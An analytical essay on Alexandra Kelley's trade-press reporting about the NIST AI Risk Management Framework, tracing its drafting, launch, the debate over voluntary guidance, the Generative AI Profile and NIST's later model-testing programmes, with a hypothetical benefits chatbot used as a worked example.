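# Alexandra Kelley's reporting on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

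## Alexandra Kelley, NIST and the drafting of the framework

Alexandra Kelley is a staff correspondent at Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication about technology in the US federal government. Her subjects there include the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it on 26 January 2023, after a year and a half of public drafting.

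According to Nextgov/FCW's *Author Archive*, Kelley covers emerging technology and previously wrote breaking news about Big Tech, the economy and the coronavirus pandemic for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. A fellowship biography, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Alexandra Kelley*, gives her current beat more specifically as AI, cybersecurity, data privacy and quantum information science. Her work also runs on two sister sites, Defense One and Route Fifty. Defense One's *Author Archive* lists her stories on military technology and some about NIST, while those in Route Fifty's *Author Archive* are more often about state and local government. The Nextgov/FCW stories cover agency purchasing, bills in committee and software newly open to government buyers, which suggests that the site's readers are mainly federal technology officials and the contractors who sell to them. An official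 may have to work with a NIST document, and a customer may ask a contractor about it.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and develops measurements and standards. It describes its mission as nonregulatory measurement science, and companies and others adopt its guidance by choice. A US agency can bind the public only where Congress has authorized it to, and Congress has not made NIST a regulator of AI. NIST can publish definitions, tests and advice, but it cannot fine a company for ignoring them.

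Congress kept to that division of labour in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to produce the framework. Representative Haley Stevens, who chaired the House subcommittee on research and technology, said at a hearing in September 2022 that her committee had led the Act's development. Lawmakers had asked for a voluntary guide, so NIST did not soften a stricter mandate by making the framework voluntary.

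### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Reducing risk serves a wider aim that NIST calls trustworthiness, which has seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes the management of harmful bias.

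NIST distinguishes between some of these terms that are close in meaning. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. Validity requires objective evidence that a system meets the needs of a specific use, and NIST treats validity and reliability together as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The characteristics can also conflict. Where data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy, and the loss may then affect decisions about fairness. Measurement can show that such a tradeoff exists, but NIST leaves the choice to the people running the system and expects them to justify it openly.

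The core of the framework consists of four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Nearly all the subcategories describe an outcome that an organisation should reach, such as clear "roles and responsibilities" or documented test sets, without specifying how to reach it. Suggested actions appear in the Playbook, an online companion. NIST says users may choose the subcategories they need and, once governance is in place, perform the functions in any order.

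To illustrate the functions, suppose an agency wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, such as whether a part-time worker can claim housing support.

Under Govern, the agency adds the chatbot to an inventory of its AI systems, works out which laws apply and decides who is accountable for it, up to an executive who takes responsibility for deploying it. If the language model belongs to a vendor, the agency also plans what to do when that model fails. These duties continue after launch because Govern applies throughout the other three functions.

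In the Map function, staff establish the context by describing who will ask the questions, what information the chatbot will lack and what harm a mistake would do. The worst mistake is probably telling a woman who qualifies that she does not, because she then never applies and the agency has no application from which to discover the error. Staff estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the chatbot at all, and an ordinary eligibility form might turn out to be the better choice.

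Under Measure, staff test for those worries. They might put real claimants' questions to the chatbot, compare its replies with answers that caseworkers have agreed on, and break down the errors by language or type of claim. They check that it fails safely when a question is beyond its knowledge. Assessors who did not build the system take part, and staff record any risk they cannot measure. Claimants also need a way to report bad answers once the service is live.

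If the chatbot proves good on office hours and required documents but poor on eligibility, the agency acts on that result under the Manage function. NIST names four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The agency could avoid this one by sending every eligibility question to a caseworker. It would also document the risks that remain, tell the people affected when something has gone wrong, and give someone the authority to switch the chatbot off.

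NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, such as how many wrong answers a chatbot may give. Where no law or sector guideline sets one, each agency defines its own. NIST does want development and deployment to stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present, until the organisation can manage it. Short of that, two agencies could work through all 72 subcategories and launch chatbots of very different quality.

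### Drafts, workshops and comments

NIST asked for public comment before it had a draft of the framework. On 29 July 2021 it published a request for information, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Anyone could respond. NIST asked what stood in the way of managing AI risks, how respondents defined and measured trustworthiness, and which existing standards it should consider. Responses were due on 19 August, but NIST (2021) later extended the deadline to 15 September.

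The first of three workshops opened on 19 October 2021, and NIST (2021) reported on the responses there. NIST released a concept paper on 13 December and invited comments on it. It said the paper drew on the request for information and the workshop.

NIST published the initial draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 17 March 2022 and said it intended to develop the remaining sections by January 2023. The second workshop ran from 29 to 31 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), so participants had less than two weeks to read the draft before discussing it.

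On 18 August 2022 NIST released the second draft together with a first version of the Playbook, which covered only two of the four functions. *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that NIST described the framework as a "living document", open to revision as users learned from applying it. Comments were due by 29 September, the same day that Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told Congress in written testimony that the agency was aiming for a final version in January. A third workshop followed on 18 and 19 October.

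The drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's launch release (NIST, 2023). Business was well represented. The US Chamber of Commerce published its letter on the initial draft, *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), in May, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, responded to the second draft. Academics also commented, including in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). NIST seems to have sought a wider range of participants over time. For the first workshop, it suggested participants from government, industry and academia. By the third, NIST (2022) had added civil society and was encouraging people from "impacted communities" to attend. The comment total does not measure how much influence any of these groups had.

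Comments may have led NIST to change how it grouped the framework's audience between drafts. In March 2022 NIST divided the audience into four broad groups of stakeholders, including the general public. In August it organized the audience around the life cycle of an AI system, using a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so that readers could find the stage at which they design, test, deploy or operate a system. The final version keeps that arrangement, with some changes by NIST to emphasize testing and evaluation.

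Decent circumstantial evidence suggests that outside views played a part. The agenda for the second workshop, published by NIST (2022), listed the framework's intended audience as a subject of the first panel, with a moderator from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In its notes to reviewers of the second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST wrote that it had incorporated the feedback it received. But the OECD scheme was also published in 2022, and NIST's staff might have adopted it without prompting. The sequence of events makes outside influence plausible but does not identify a commenter who asked for the change.

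### How the trade press covered the drafts

No article from 2021 or 2022 under Kelley's byline has been found on the drafts, the workshops or NIST's related guidance on bias. Nextgov covered the process in at least two articles without bylines, which are attributed here only to Nextgov.

The earlier one, Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), appeared in August, while the request for information was still open. It draws on that request and on an email from Tabassi, the only person it quotes. She wanted the framework to supply "a common language" for designers, developers, users and evaluators, and thought its success depended on agreement about the main characteristics of trustworthiness, with room for users to adapt the terms. These aims are in tension, because the more freely each organisation adapts a term, the less two organisations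 can assume that they mean the same thing by it.

Tabassi also told Nextgov that drafting in public could help bring about wider adoption of the voluntary guide. This was a reasonable hope, since people who have argued over a text know what is in it and may feel some ownership of it. But it was still untested in August 2021, and Nextgov reported it without a second opinion from a company or agency that might use the framework. The article was most useful as a notice to readers that they could still take part. Its dates soon became outdated, through no fault of the reporting. Tabassi had expected a workshop "likely in September" and thought version 1.0 could appear by the end of 2022, but the workshop took place in October and the framework came out in January 2023.

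Nextgov's *NIST Advocates Human-Centric Focus of AI Tech* (2022) covered a companion document, NIST's guidance on identifying and managing bias in AI. In it, NIST researchers argued for a "socio-technical" approach, which looks for bias in the people and institutions around a system as well as in its data and code. In the benefits example, a chatbot might score equally well for every group in a test and still fail claimants who cannot get online. Nextgov quoted Reva Schwartz, NIST's principal investigator for AI bias, who said that organisations often fall back on "overly technical solutions". She also said that a wide range of commenters had stressed the importance of factors beyond the technology. Because Schwartz co-wrote the document, her account is stronger evidence that NIST listened to commenters than anything available for the framework's audience section, but she was describing support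 for an approach and did not name a passage that NIST had rewritten.

The article is accurate on the main point, giving the same three categories of bias as the NIST guidance: systemic, statistical and human. Its opening is less precise, because Nextgov presents the guidance as a warning to federal agencies about "systemic and racial biases", although the document is also meant for private organisations and race is not one of its categories. An editor writing for federal officials might well choose that emphasis.

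The larger omission is the framework itself, which the article never mentions. NIST had described the bias guidance as connected to the framework, and it announced the guidance and the framework's initial draft in a single release on 17 March 2022. In the final framework, NIST kept the three categories under slightly longer names and referred readers to the bias guidance for more. FedScoop, another trade site about federal technology, included the link in its headline, *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*. Nextgov's article gave a sound summary of the guidance but didn't tell readers that they could comment on the draft framework.

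FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) also covers the second draft. It focuses on what had changed since March, including the new audience section and a fuller account of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. According to the article, NIST was inviting evaluations of the framework's effectiveness and examples of its use in particular sectors. A NIST spokesperson said that the Playbook was half finished and that feedback would help complete it. The article also lists the email address and deadline for comments, along with the option of saving remarks for the October workshop.

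This was about the right amount of information for a contractor deciding whether to write to NIST that month. It was less helpful to anyone trying to judge the draft, who needed to know what the Chamber of Commerce or the Berkeley researchers wanted changed and would have to read their letters to find out.

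## The January 2023 launch report and the meaning of "voluntary"

Kelley covered the finished framework on the day of its release, in Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). OODA Loop's *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reprints much of that article, names Kelley as the article's author, and places her at the launch event.

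Kelley begins with the release and names greater trustworthiness and lower risk as the framework's two themes. She then spends nearly a third of the article explaining the four functions, before turning to reactions from business, Congress and the White House. She doesn't mention that the framework is voluntary until after these reactions, though many of her readers would have wanted to know sooner whether they had to do anything. She closes with a deadline for comments.

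Her account of the functions is compact and mostly sound. Its most useful passage quotes NIST's warning that metrics often grow out of an institution's own processes and may reflect factors unrelated to the harm. The agency with the benefits chatbot, for example, might count how many conversations end without a call to a caseworker, a number that would look good even if claimants were giving up.

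Kelley's summary gets two details wrong. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that measurement should follow "scientific, legal, and ethical norms", but Kelley writes "universal scientific and ethical norms", omitting "legal". She also illustrates the Manage function with a sentence about users' greater capacity to evaluate trustworthiness, which NIST wrote about Measure.

### The people quoted

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said the framework would help organisations that had already committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice". At the end of the article, she appealed to them to use it.

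Navrina Singh is the only person from business in the article. She is chief executive of Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI systems, and sat on the Commerce Department's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. She said most of her customers wanted a way to build their capacity for responsible AI, and that the Govern function served them well. They hoped to apply the other three functions to particular uses next. Hers is the most informative quotation in the article because she dealt with likely users and could say what they still had to work out. She also had a commercial interest in their working it out. Kelley mentions her committee seat but describes her company only as an "AI startup".

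Alondra Nelson, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that her office had given NIST extensive input, and she praised the framework for considering AI together with its effects on people. She also noted in her prepared text, *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Nelson, 2023), that President Biden had called on Congress that month to pass bipartisan legislation on these issues. Kelley leaves out this call, which would have shown her readers that the White House wanted new law alongside the voluntary guidance.

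The article attributes its remaining quotation to Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, probably in error. In it, the speaker says the framework's "rights affirming approach" could maximize benefits and reduce "the likelihood of any degree of harm". Locascio's prepared remarks, published by NIST, contain almost the same sentence, but with "the likelihood and degree of harm". The difference looks like a mishearing. MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, another same-day report, quotes Lofgren in much plainer language, asking for "some guardrails" that would not impede the technology. Lofgren may have repeated Locascio's line, and the recording of the event would settle the matter. If she did not, the article contains no quotation from Congress, and the apparent endorsement by a lawmaker came from NIST's own director.

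All four people Kelley quotes support the framework. This is common in launch coverage, since the speakers are there to celebrate, and MeriTalk also quoted only supporters. But VentureBeat published critical comments the same day, at least one of them sent by email, so a same-day deadline did not rule out including criticism.

### Steps, scope and the comment deadline

Kelley writes that Map "comes next" after Govern and that Manage is "the final step". NIST writes that the actions are not "necessarily an ordered set of steps". Her sequence has a basis, since NIST expects most users to start with Map once governance is in place and then continue to Measure or Manage. But it leaves out that NIST wants organisations to keep returning to the earlier functions as circumstances change. An agency that took Manage for the end of the process might not test its chatbot again when the rules on housing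 support changed.

Kelley writes that the project "aims to be universally applicable to any AI technology across all sectors". This closely follows Locascio's speech, and "aims" is accurate because NIST lists universal applicability among the attributes it was striving for. Kelley omits NIST's reservation, in the same document, that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable. For example, a hospital and a video game company can both use the four functions, but the hospital may find that nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of missed diagnoses.

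Kelley gives the comment deadline for the wrong document. She writes that NIST would accept comments on the AI RMF 1.0 until 27 February 2023, but NIST had already finished that document. In a bulletin sent on launch day, NIST said it was releasing the Playbook for public comment, and MeriTalk also reported the February date as applying to the Playbook. The date was only a cut-off for the Playbook's next version, because NIST welcomed suggestions at any time. Locascio did ask for feedback on how organisations used the framework, but she set no deadline, and NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028.

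An editor's note at the foot of the article says that Nextgov updated it to reflect the planned launch of a revised Playbook. The correction fixed the second half of the sentence, on what would appear in spring, but not the first. A contractor could still have thought that the framework would remain a draft for another month.

The first complete Playbook appeared on 30 March 2023, according to NIST, with options for filtering its suggestions. NIST released it with the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, a website that collects the framework and related guidance, and tied the announcement to that week's White House Summit for Democracy. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center* (2023), which has no confirmed byline, described the site as support for industry practice "absent overarching federal law" and misnamed the framework the "AI Resource Management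 Framework". NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

### What "voluntary" means

Kelley defines "voluntary" as meaning that the framework comes "with no penalties or rewards associated with its adoption". This accurately describes NIST's own conduct, since NIST will not fine organisations that ignore the framework and does not pay or certify those that follow it. The Playbook is also optional, and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find relevant.

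NIST cannot guarantee that the phrase is literally true, though, because others can attach consequences to the framework. A customer may prefer a supplier that uses it, which is a reward. A legislature or purchasing office may require it, and it then stops being voluntary for the organisations concerned. Organisations must also still follow the regulations that already cover them, as NIST tells them to. The agency with the chatbot may disregard all 72 subcategories, but it still has to obey the law on discrimination. "Voluntary" therefore means that NIST itself imposes no consequence for using or ignoring the framework.

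Kelley compares the framework with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. The Blueprint is a set of principles for protecting people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms. The comparison is helpful because readers could easily mistake a document called a Bill of Rights for law. Brookings' article *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023) notes that neither document is legally binding.

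The Blueprint sets out the protections that people affected by an AI system should have, whereas NIST wrote the framework for organisations running such systems and covered many kinds of risk, including threats to rights. Nelson called the two "complementary", and the Brookings commentator, a former Commerce Department official, saw the framework as a way to put the Blueprint's principles into practice. Kelley reports that both are voluntary and put human experience first, but she does not explain why the government needed two documents.

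### The case for voluntary guidance

The people Kelley quotes rely on an argument that none of them states in full. Its premises are that organisations want to manage AI risk but lack a method, that they will use guidance they helped draft, and that using it reduces harm. If all three are true, NIST can make AI safer without compelling anyone.

Singh's and Locascio's comments support the claim about unmet demand. Singh's customers were looking for a mechanism, and Locascio spoke of organisations that had principles but had not yet put them into practice. Andrew Burt, a lawyer at the firm BNH.AI, similarly told VentureBeat that practitioners often felt they were "operating in the Wild West". These comments are good evidence that some organisations wanted help, but weaker evidence about organisations in general, since a company that pays for AI governance software already cares about the subject.

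Nelson and Locascio say less about whether participation leads to use. Nelson's account of her office's input shows that NIST consulted widely, and Locascio expresses hope that people will adopt the framework. NIST also released statements that day from organisations already committed to using or promoting the framework, which provided a little more evidence than Kelley reported.

NIST's own record was the best available test of whether voluntary guidance would work, and it was mixed. Brookings describes two earlier voluntary frameworks that NIST also developed through extensive consultation. The Cybersecurity Framework of 2014 spread to a large majority of US companies and to several foreign governments. The Privacy Framework of 2020 had much less effect, because European and Californian privacy laws were already in force and companies had built their compliance programmes around them. Since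 NIST consulted extensively on both, timing explains the difference better, and the AI framework's timing looked good in January 2023. The cybersecurity example also makes voluntary guidance look somewhat more effective than it is, because the federal government and 20 states had made that framework mandatory for their agencies.

None of the four offers evidence that using the framework reduces harm. The claim attributed to Lofgren, that the framework "can" reduce harm, describes its purpose. NIST also had no results and left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

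Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves was franker about this at the same event. Graves (2023), in *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce*, said the framework's true value would depend on "its actual use and whether it changes processes and culture". He asked how readily smaller companies could apply it and said the key question was whether it would lead to more trustworthy AI. Kelley does not quote him, though his questions would have given her article some doubt from inside the government without her having to find an opponent.

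### Incentives and generality

The main objection on record is that, without oversight or possible liability, organisations have little reason to spend money on following the framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, made this argument to NIST four months before the launch, in *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022). EPIC added that some organisations might falsely claim to follow the framework to benefit from NIST's reputation. It somewhat overstates this second danger, because laws against deceiving customers still cover a company that lies about its practices. The lack of incentive is a serious concern. If the benefits chatbot wrongly turns a woman away, the harm falls on her, and the agency still saves money on staff.

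The American Civil Liberties Union raised a related problem in its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which asked NIST to address profit incentives and give affected communities more than a "consultative" role. In the final version, NIST calls for organisations to consult those communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the agency using the framework would decide for itself whether to consult claimants.

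EPIC wanted NIST to write enforcement actions and penalties into the framework. Since NIST is not a regulator, that demand was better directed at Congress. The Brookings commentary suggests that the lack of legal force could be "a feature, not a drawback". Lawmakers have to define exactly whom a binding rule covers, and in early 2023 the European Union was still arguing over the definition of AI and the treatment of general-purpose systems. The European Commission expected its proposal to regulate only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. NIST could address every organisation at once and revise its advice as the technology changed. The commentator also credits the Cybersecurity Framework with helping build consensus for later legislation.

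This is a good defence of having voluntary guidance, but it does not answer the point about incentives. NIST itself concedes that using the framework "alone" will not provide the appropriate incentives. On launch day, EPIC's *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) said the guidance would improve most businesses' practices, but repeated that regulation or legislation was urgently needed. Both sides could accept guidance now and law later, but they differed over how long the law could wait.

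The critics in VentureBeat had more practical complaints. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, found the framework "so high-level and generic" that it was only a starting point for thinking about a specific product. Kjell Carlsson of Domino Data Lab, a data science software company, feared that risk managers with no experience of AI would impose it from above and produce "a false sense of security". But Burt thought NIST had given clear guidance that organisations could apply flexibly, and he expected it to set the standard worldwide.

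Thompson seems right about the document as it stood in January. A team building the chatbot would learn from it to test for errors, but not which errors matter in housing claims. NIST intended the Playbook and sector-specific profiles to fill some of that gap, but at that point the Playbook was unfinished and NIST was still asking organisations to send in profiles. Carlsson's worry depends more on who does the work. Under a voluntary framework, a company can leave out the domain experts and independent assessors and still tell its board that it uses the AI RMF.

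## Reports on the follow-up work: generative AI, shared terms and testing

In June 2023 NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The group's first job was to gather advice for a profile, which adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. Profiles were the part of NIST's plan that could address the criticism that the framework was too general.

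Nextgov/FCW's *NIST launches new working group to tackle AI risks*, whose author is unconfirmed, reports the White House announcement, made about two days after President Biden met AI experts in California. The article quotes official statements by Locascio on the "unprecedented speed, scale and potential impact" of the technology and by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the need for guidance. It also reports that volunteers had until 9 July to apply and that the group would meet online.

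The article also gives the group's later goals, which were to support NIST's testing of generative AI and eventually to look for ways to use the technology on problems such as health and climate change. It leaves out the most concrete item in NIST's notice (reposted by the American Economic Association), which was that the group would help NIST take part in that year's AI Village at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Nextgov/FCW mentions the profile only in its last sentence and doesn't explain what a profile is.

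A profile takes the outcomes in the framework and suggests actions suited to the technology. Under the subcategory Manage 2.4, an organisation should have a way to override or switch off a system that does not perform as intended, and should make clear who is responsible for doing so. The agency with the benefits chatbot could meet that by naming an official. The law firm WilmerHale's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software* (2024) describes four suggested actions that the finished profile adds to this subcategory, one of which is to set specific criteria for deactivation and review them regularly. An agency that followed this advice would decide before launch when the official should switch the chatbot off, perhaps after a certain number of wrong eligibility answers in a week, though NIST leaves the number to the agency.

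### The December 2023 article on vocabulary

Kelley's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development*, published in Defense One in December 2023, covers the meaning of AI terms. She reports on a talk that Elham Tabassi, by then associate director for emerging technologies at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, gave at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance.

Tabassi said it was "difficult, but really important" for people to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way, and she contrasted the use of AI in health care, autonomous vehicles and finance. Kelley doesn't say what "bias" would mean in each field. A bank might worry that a model refuses loans to one group more often than another. A carmaker might worry that its cameras detect some pedestrians later than others, and a hospital might worry that software underestimates how ill certain patients are. A statistician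 would also call a thermometer biased if it always read two degrees too high, even though the error is the same for everyone.

According to Kelley, Tabassi said that quantitative scientists and people with social science backgrounds bring different recommendations, and that combining them is hard but necessary if AI standards are to be democratic. Tabassi put agreeing on terms ahead of developing metrics. She said AI systems are "more than just a computer algorithm", and she wanted evaluators to examine a system's "societal robustness" as well as its technical robustness, and to consider where and how a person is involved.

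An invented example can test her ordering of terms before metrics. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers ask the benefits chatbot whether they qualify for housing support, and caseworkers then work out the correct answers.

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who ask | 100 | 100 |
| People who qualify | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified people told yes | 48 | 24 |
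| Unqualified people told yes | 4 | 7 |
| Everyone told yes | 52 | 31 |

One definition of bias compares how often the chatbot says yes to each group. By this definition it is biased, because it says yes to 52 percent of one group and 31 percent of the other. Another definition compares how often it wrongly turns away people who qualify. It turns away 12 of 60 qualified English speakers and 6 of 30 qualified Spanish speakers, which is 20 percent in both groups, so by this definition it shows no bias.

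The agency cannot simply satisfy both. To bring the Spanish speakers up to 52, the chatbot would have to say yes to 21 more of them. Only six qualified Spanish speakers had been told no, so at least 15 of the new answers would be false.

This supports Tabassi, because a contractor asked to "measure bias" could honestly report either result, and the agency would not know what the contractor had measured. But the order is probably less strict in practice than Kelley's summary suggests, because people often find out that they had not agreed on a term when they write the metric. For example, two officials might agree that bias means an unfair difference between groups and discover only from the table that they disagree about which difference is unfair.

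The second definition looks better suited to benefits, where the worst mistake is to turn away someone who qualifies. But it doesn't settle everything, because it depends on the caseworkers being right. If they have misjudged Spanish speakers' claims for years, the chatbot can copy their mistakes and still pass, whereas the gap between 52 and 31 would at least give somebody a reason to investigate.

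NIST had released a glossary in March 2023, before Tabassi spoke, but Kelley does not mention it. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. They began work in early 2022, had about 150 terms by May and finished with 511, drawing on technical standards, scholarly papers, law and, where necessary, journalism. Two of the four authors worked at BNH.AI, the firm of Andrew Burt, who had praised the framework to VentureBeat at its launch.

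The glossary differs from the dictionary in Kelley's headline because Atherton and colleagues wanted to make readers aware of several meanings for each term, rather than "to declare one specific meaning". It gives at least two definitions for 218 of the terms. This aim is more modest than having everyone understand "bias" in the same way, and perhaps more achievable. A bank and a hospital don't need the same definition if each states which one it is using. A glossary with several definitions of a term would be enough for the agency and its contractor, provided that the contract named one of them.

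Tabassi also asked for people and the system to be judged together, which matters because an accurate chatbot can still mislead. It might correctly tell a woman that she "may be eligible subject to verification", and she might take that as a polite refusal. A test that compares the chatbot's answers with the caseworkers' would count that answer as a success. NIST later started a programme, ARIA, to test AI in its social setting, which is closer to what Tabassi described.

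Kelley quotes nobody else at the roundtable, so her readers don't learn whether the social scientists agreed with Tabassi about the order of work. She also writes that Biden's October 2023 executive order gave NIST new responsibilities in "federal AI regulatory and research". "Regulatory" is misleading, since the duties she lists are writing guidelines, creating test environments and running a new AI Safety Institute.

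On 29 September 2026, President Trump changed the most basic term by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*. Developers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some agencies still write "AI". The order applies the word to existing systems, including chatbots that get housing rules wrong. Tabassi wanted experts to agree on a term's meaning before anyone built on it, but the order changed the label before any such agreement.

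### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the draft Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024, one of four documents that Biden's order had prompted. In the draft, the law firm Hogan Lovells counted 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and more than 400 actions that developers could take. NIST asked for comments by 2 June.

According to NIST, Amazon, the American Bankers Association, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, a group of music industry associations and some private individuals all replied. NIST released the final version on 26 July, the 270th day after the executive order. It kept 12 risks but had only about half as many suggested actions. NIST's staff had less than eight weeks between the close of comments and the final text, which left little time for a full rewrite. The shorter list probably made the profile easier to use, but roughly 200 actions is still a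 lot for a small company, and Deputy Secretary Graves had asked at the framework's launch how readily small companies could apply the framework.

One of the 12 risks is confabulation, which most people call "hallucination". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) describes it as the confident presentation of false content in response to a prompt. It becomes dangerous when a user believes the content and acts on it. NIST notes that commenters objected to the term "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to software.

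In the profile, NIST links confabulation to several subcategories, including Measure 2.5, under which an organisation shows that a system is valid and reliable and documents the limits of that finding. The suggested actions there include checking the sources and citations in a system's output, before launch and during use, and not judging its performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

If the chatbot told a part-time worker that she could not claim housing support and cited a regulation that does not exist, staff following the first suggestion would look up the regulation and find nothing. The second suggestion would stop a manager from approving the chatbot on the basis of ten good answers in a demonstration. Both are sensible, but looking up citations will not by itself catch an answer that misreads a real regulation.

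Searches found no report by Kelley on the draft or final profile. FedScoop covered the drafts and quoted Locascio's prepared statement that the risks of generative AI were "significantly different" from those of traditional software. Miller (2024), an outside observer, called the documents "substantial but incremental" in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*.

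### Testing for national security

The profile is advice to organisations about their own systems. NIST also tests models or helps others test them, and Kelley covered two of these efforts.

Kelley's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (Defense One, November 2024) covers the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, or TRAINS. The AI Safety Institute at NIST formed it with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Kelley explains that members would evaluate models in their own fields, such as nuclear security or cybersecurity. This expertise is the main reason for having a task force. A NIST computer scientist may not know whether a model's detailed instructions for handling radioactive material would work, but someone at a national laboratory will.

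Her only quotation is from a press statement in which Raimondo calls safe AI a "national security imperative". Kelley adds a useful warning that the institute's future was uncertain because Trump had just won the election and intended to repeal Biden's order.

She was right to raise it, although the task force survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. NIST says TRAINS continued to grow and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. A March presentation by NIST (2026) shows CAISI chairing the task force and working with AI developers and with outside evaluators such as METR and RAND.

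The centre, which now uses the initials CAISSI, has also encouraged new methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test from the company Scale AI meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. In November 2026 the centre requested comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. To measure it, evaluators have to study the person and the system together, much as Tabassi asked in 2023.

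### The July 2026 evaluation platform

Kelley's other report on testing is *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Defense One, 2026), written for Nextgov/FCW on 27 July. It describes the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which NIST runs models on data their developers have never seen.

A common weakness of AI tests is that public questions may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by reproducing answers it was trained on. To avoid this, NIST collects unpublished datasets from one group of participants and models from another, then runs the tests itself. Kelley explains this arrangement clearly, including the rule that nobody may train a model on the test data.

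The first three tasks all involve images, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives a different measure for each:

- In the quantum science task, models interpret images connected with the control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. There are 641 trials, and NIST scores them by mean squared error, which penalizes one large miss more heavily than several small ones.
- The genomics task has 10,000 trials on images of genetic variants. NIST uses the average error rate.
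- For public safety, models look for emergencies in 3,000 trials. The score is a detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms according to how costly each is.

The last measure raises the same problem as Tabassi's talk. One model might miss 10 percent of fires and raise a false alarm on 2 percent of harmless images, while another misses 2 percent and raises false alarms on 10 percent. If half the images show fires and both mistakes count equally, the models tie. If a missed fire counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the first model's score is more than three times worse than the second's. NIST can't rank the models until someone decides how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm.

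Kelley calls AITE a tool for "AI model safety analysis" and says its goal is a "universal rubric". Neither description fits NIST's account well. NIST says AITE will measure performance and the state of the art, and doesn't list safety among the programme's purposes. One task concerns public safety, but NIST scores how well a model spots an emergency. All models that attempt a task share the same data and scoring, but each of the three tasks has its own measure.

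She also presents AITE as the latest step in the Trump administration's work with large developers on model safety, and connects it with agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached with the Commerce Department in May for testing through CAISI. Both programmes are voluntary and involve NIST, but a different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs AITE, which is open to anyone who accepts the rules. A high AITE score on reading genetic data is good news for the developer, whereas a high score on a CAISI test of weapons knowledge may be a reason to restrict the model.

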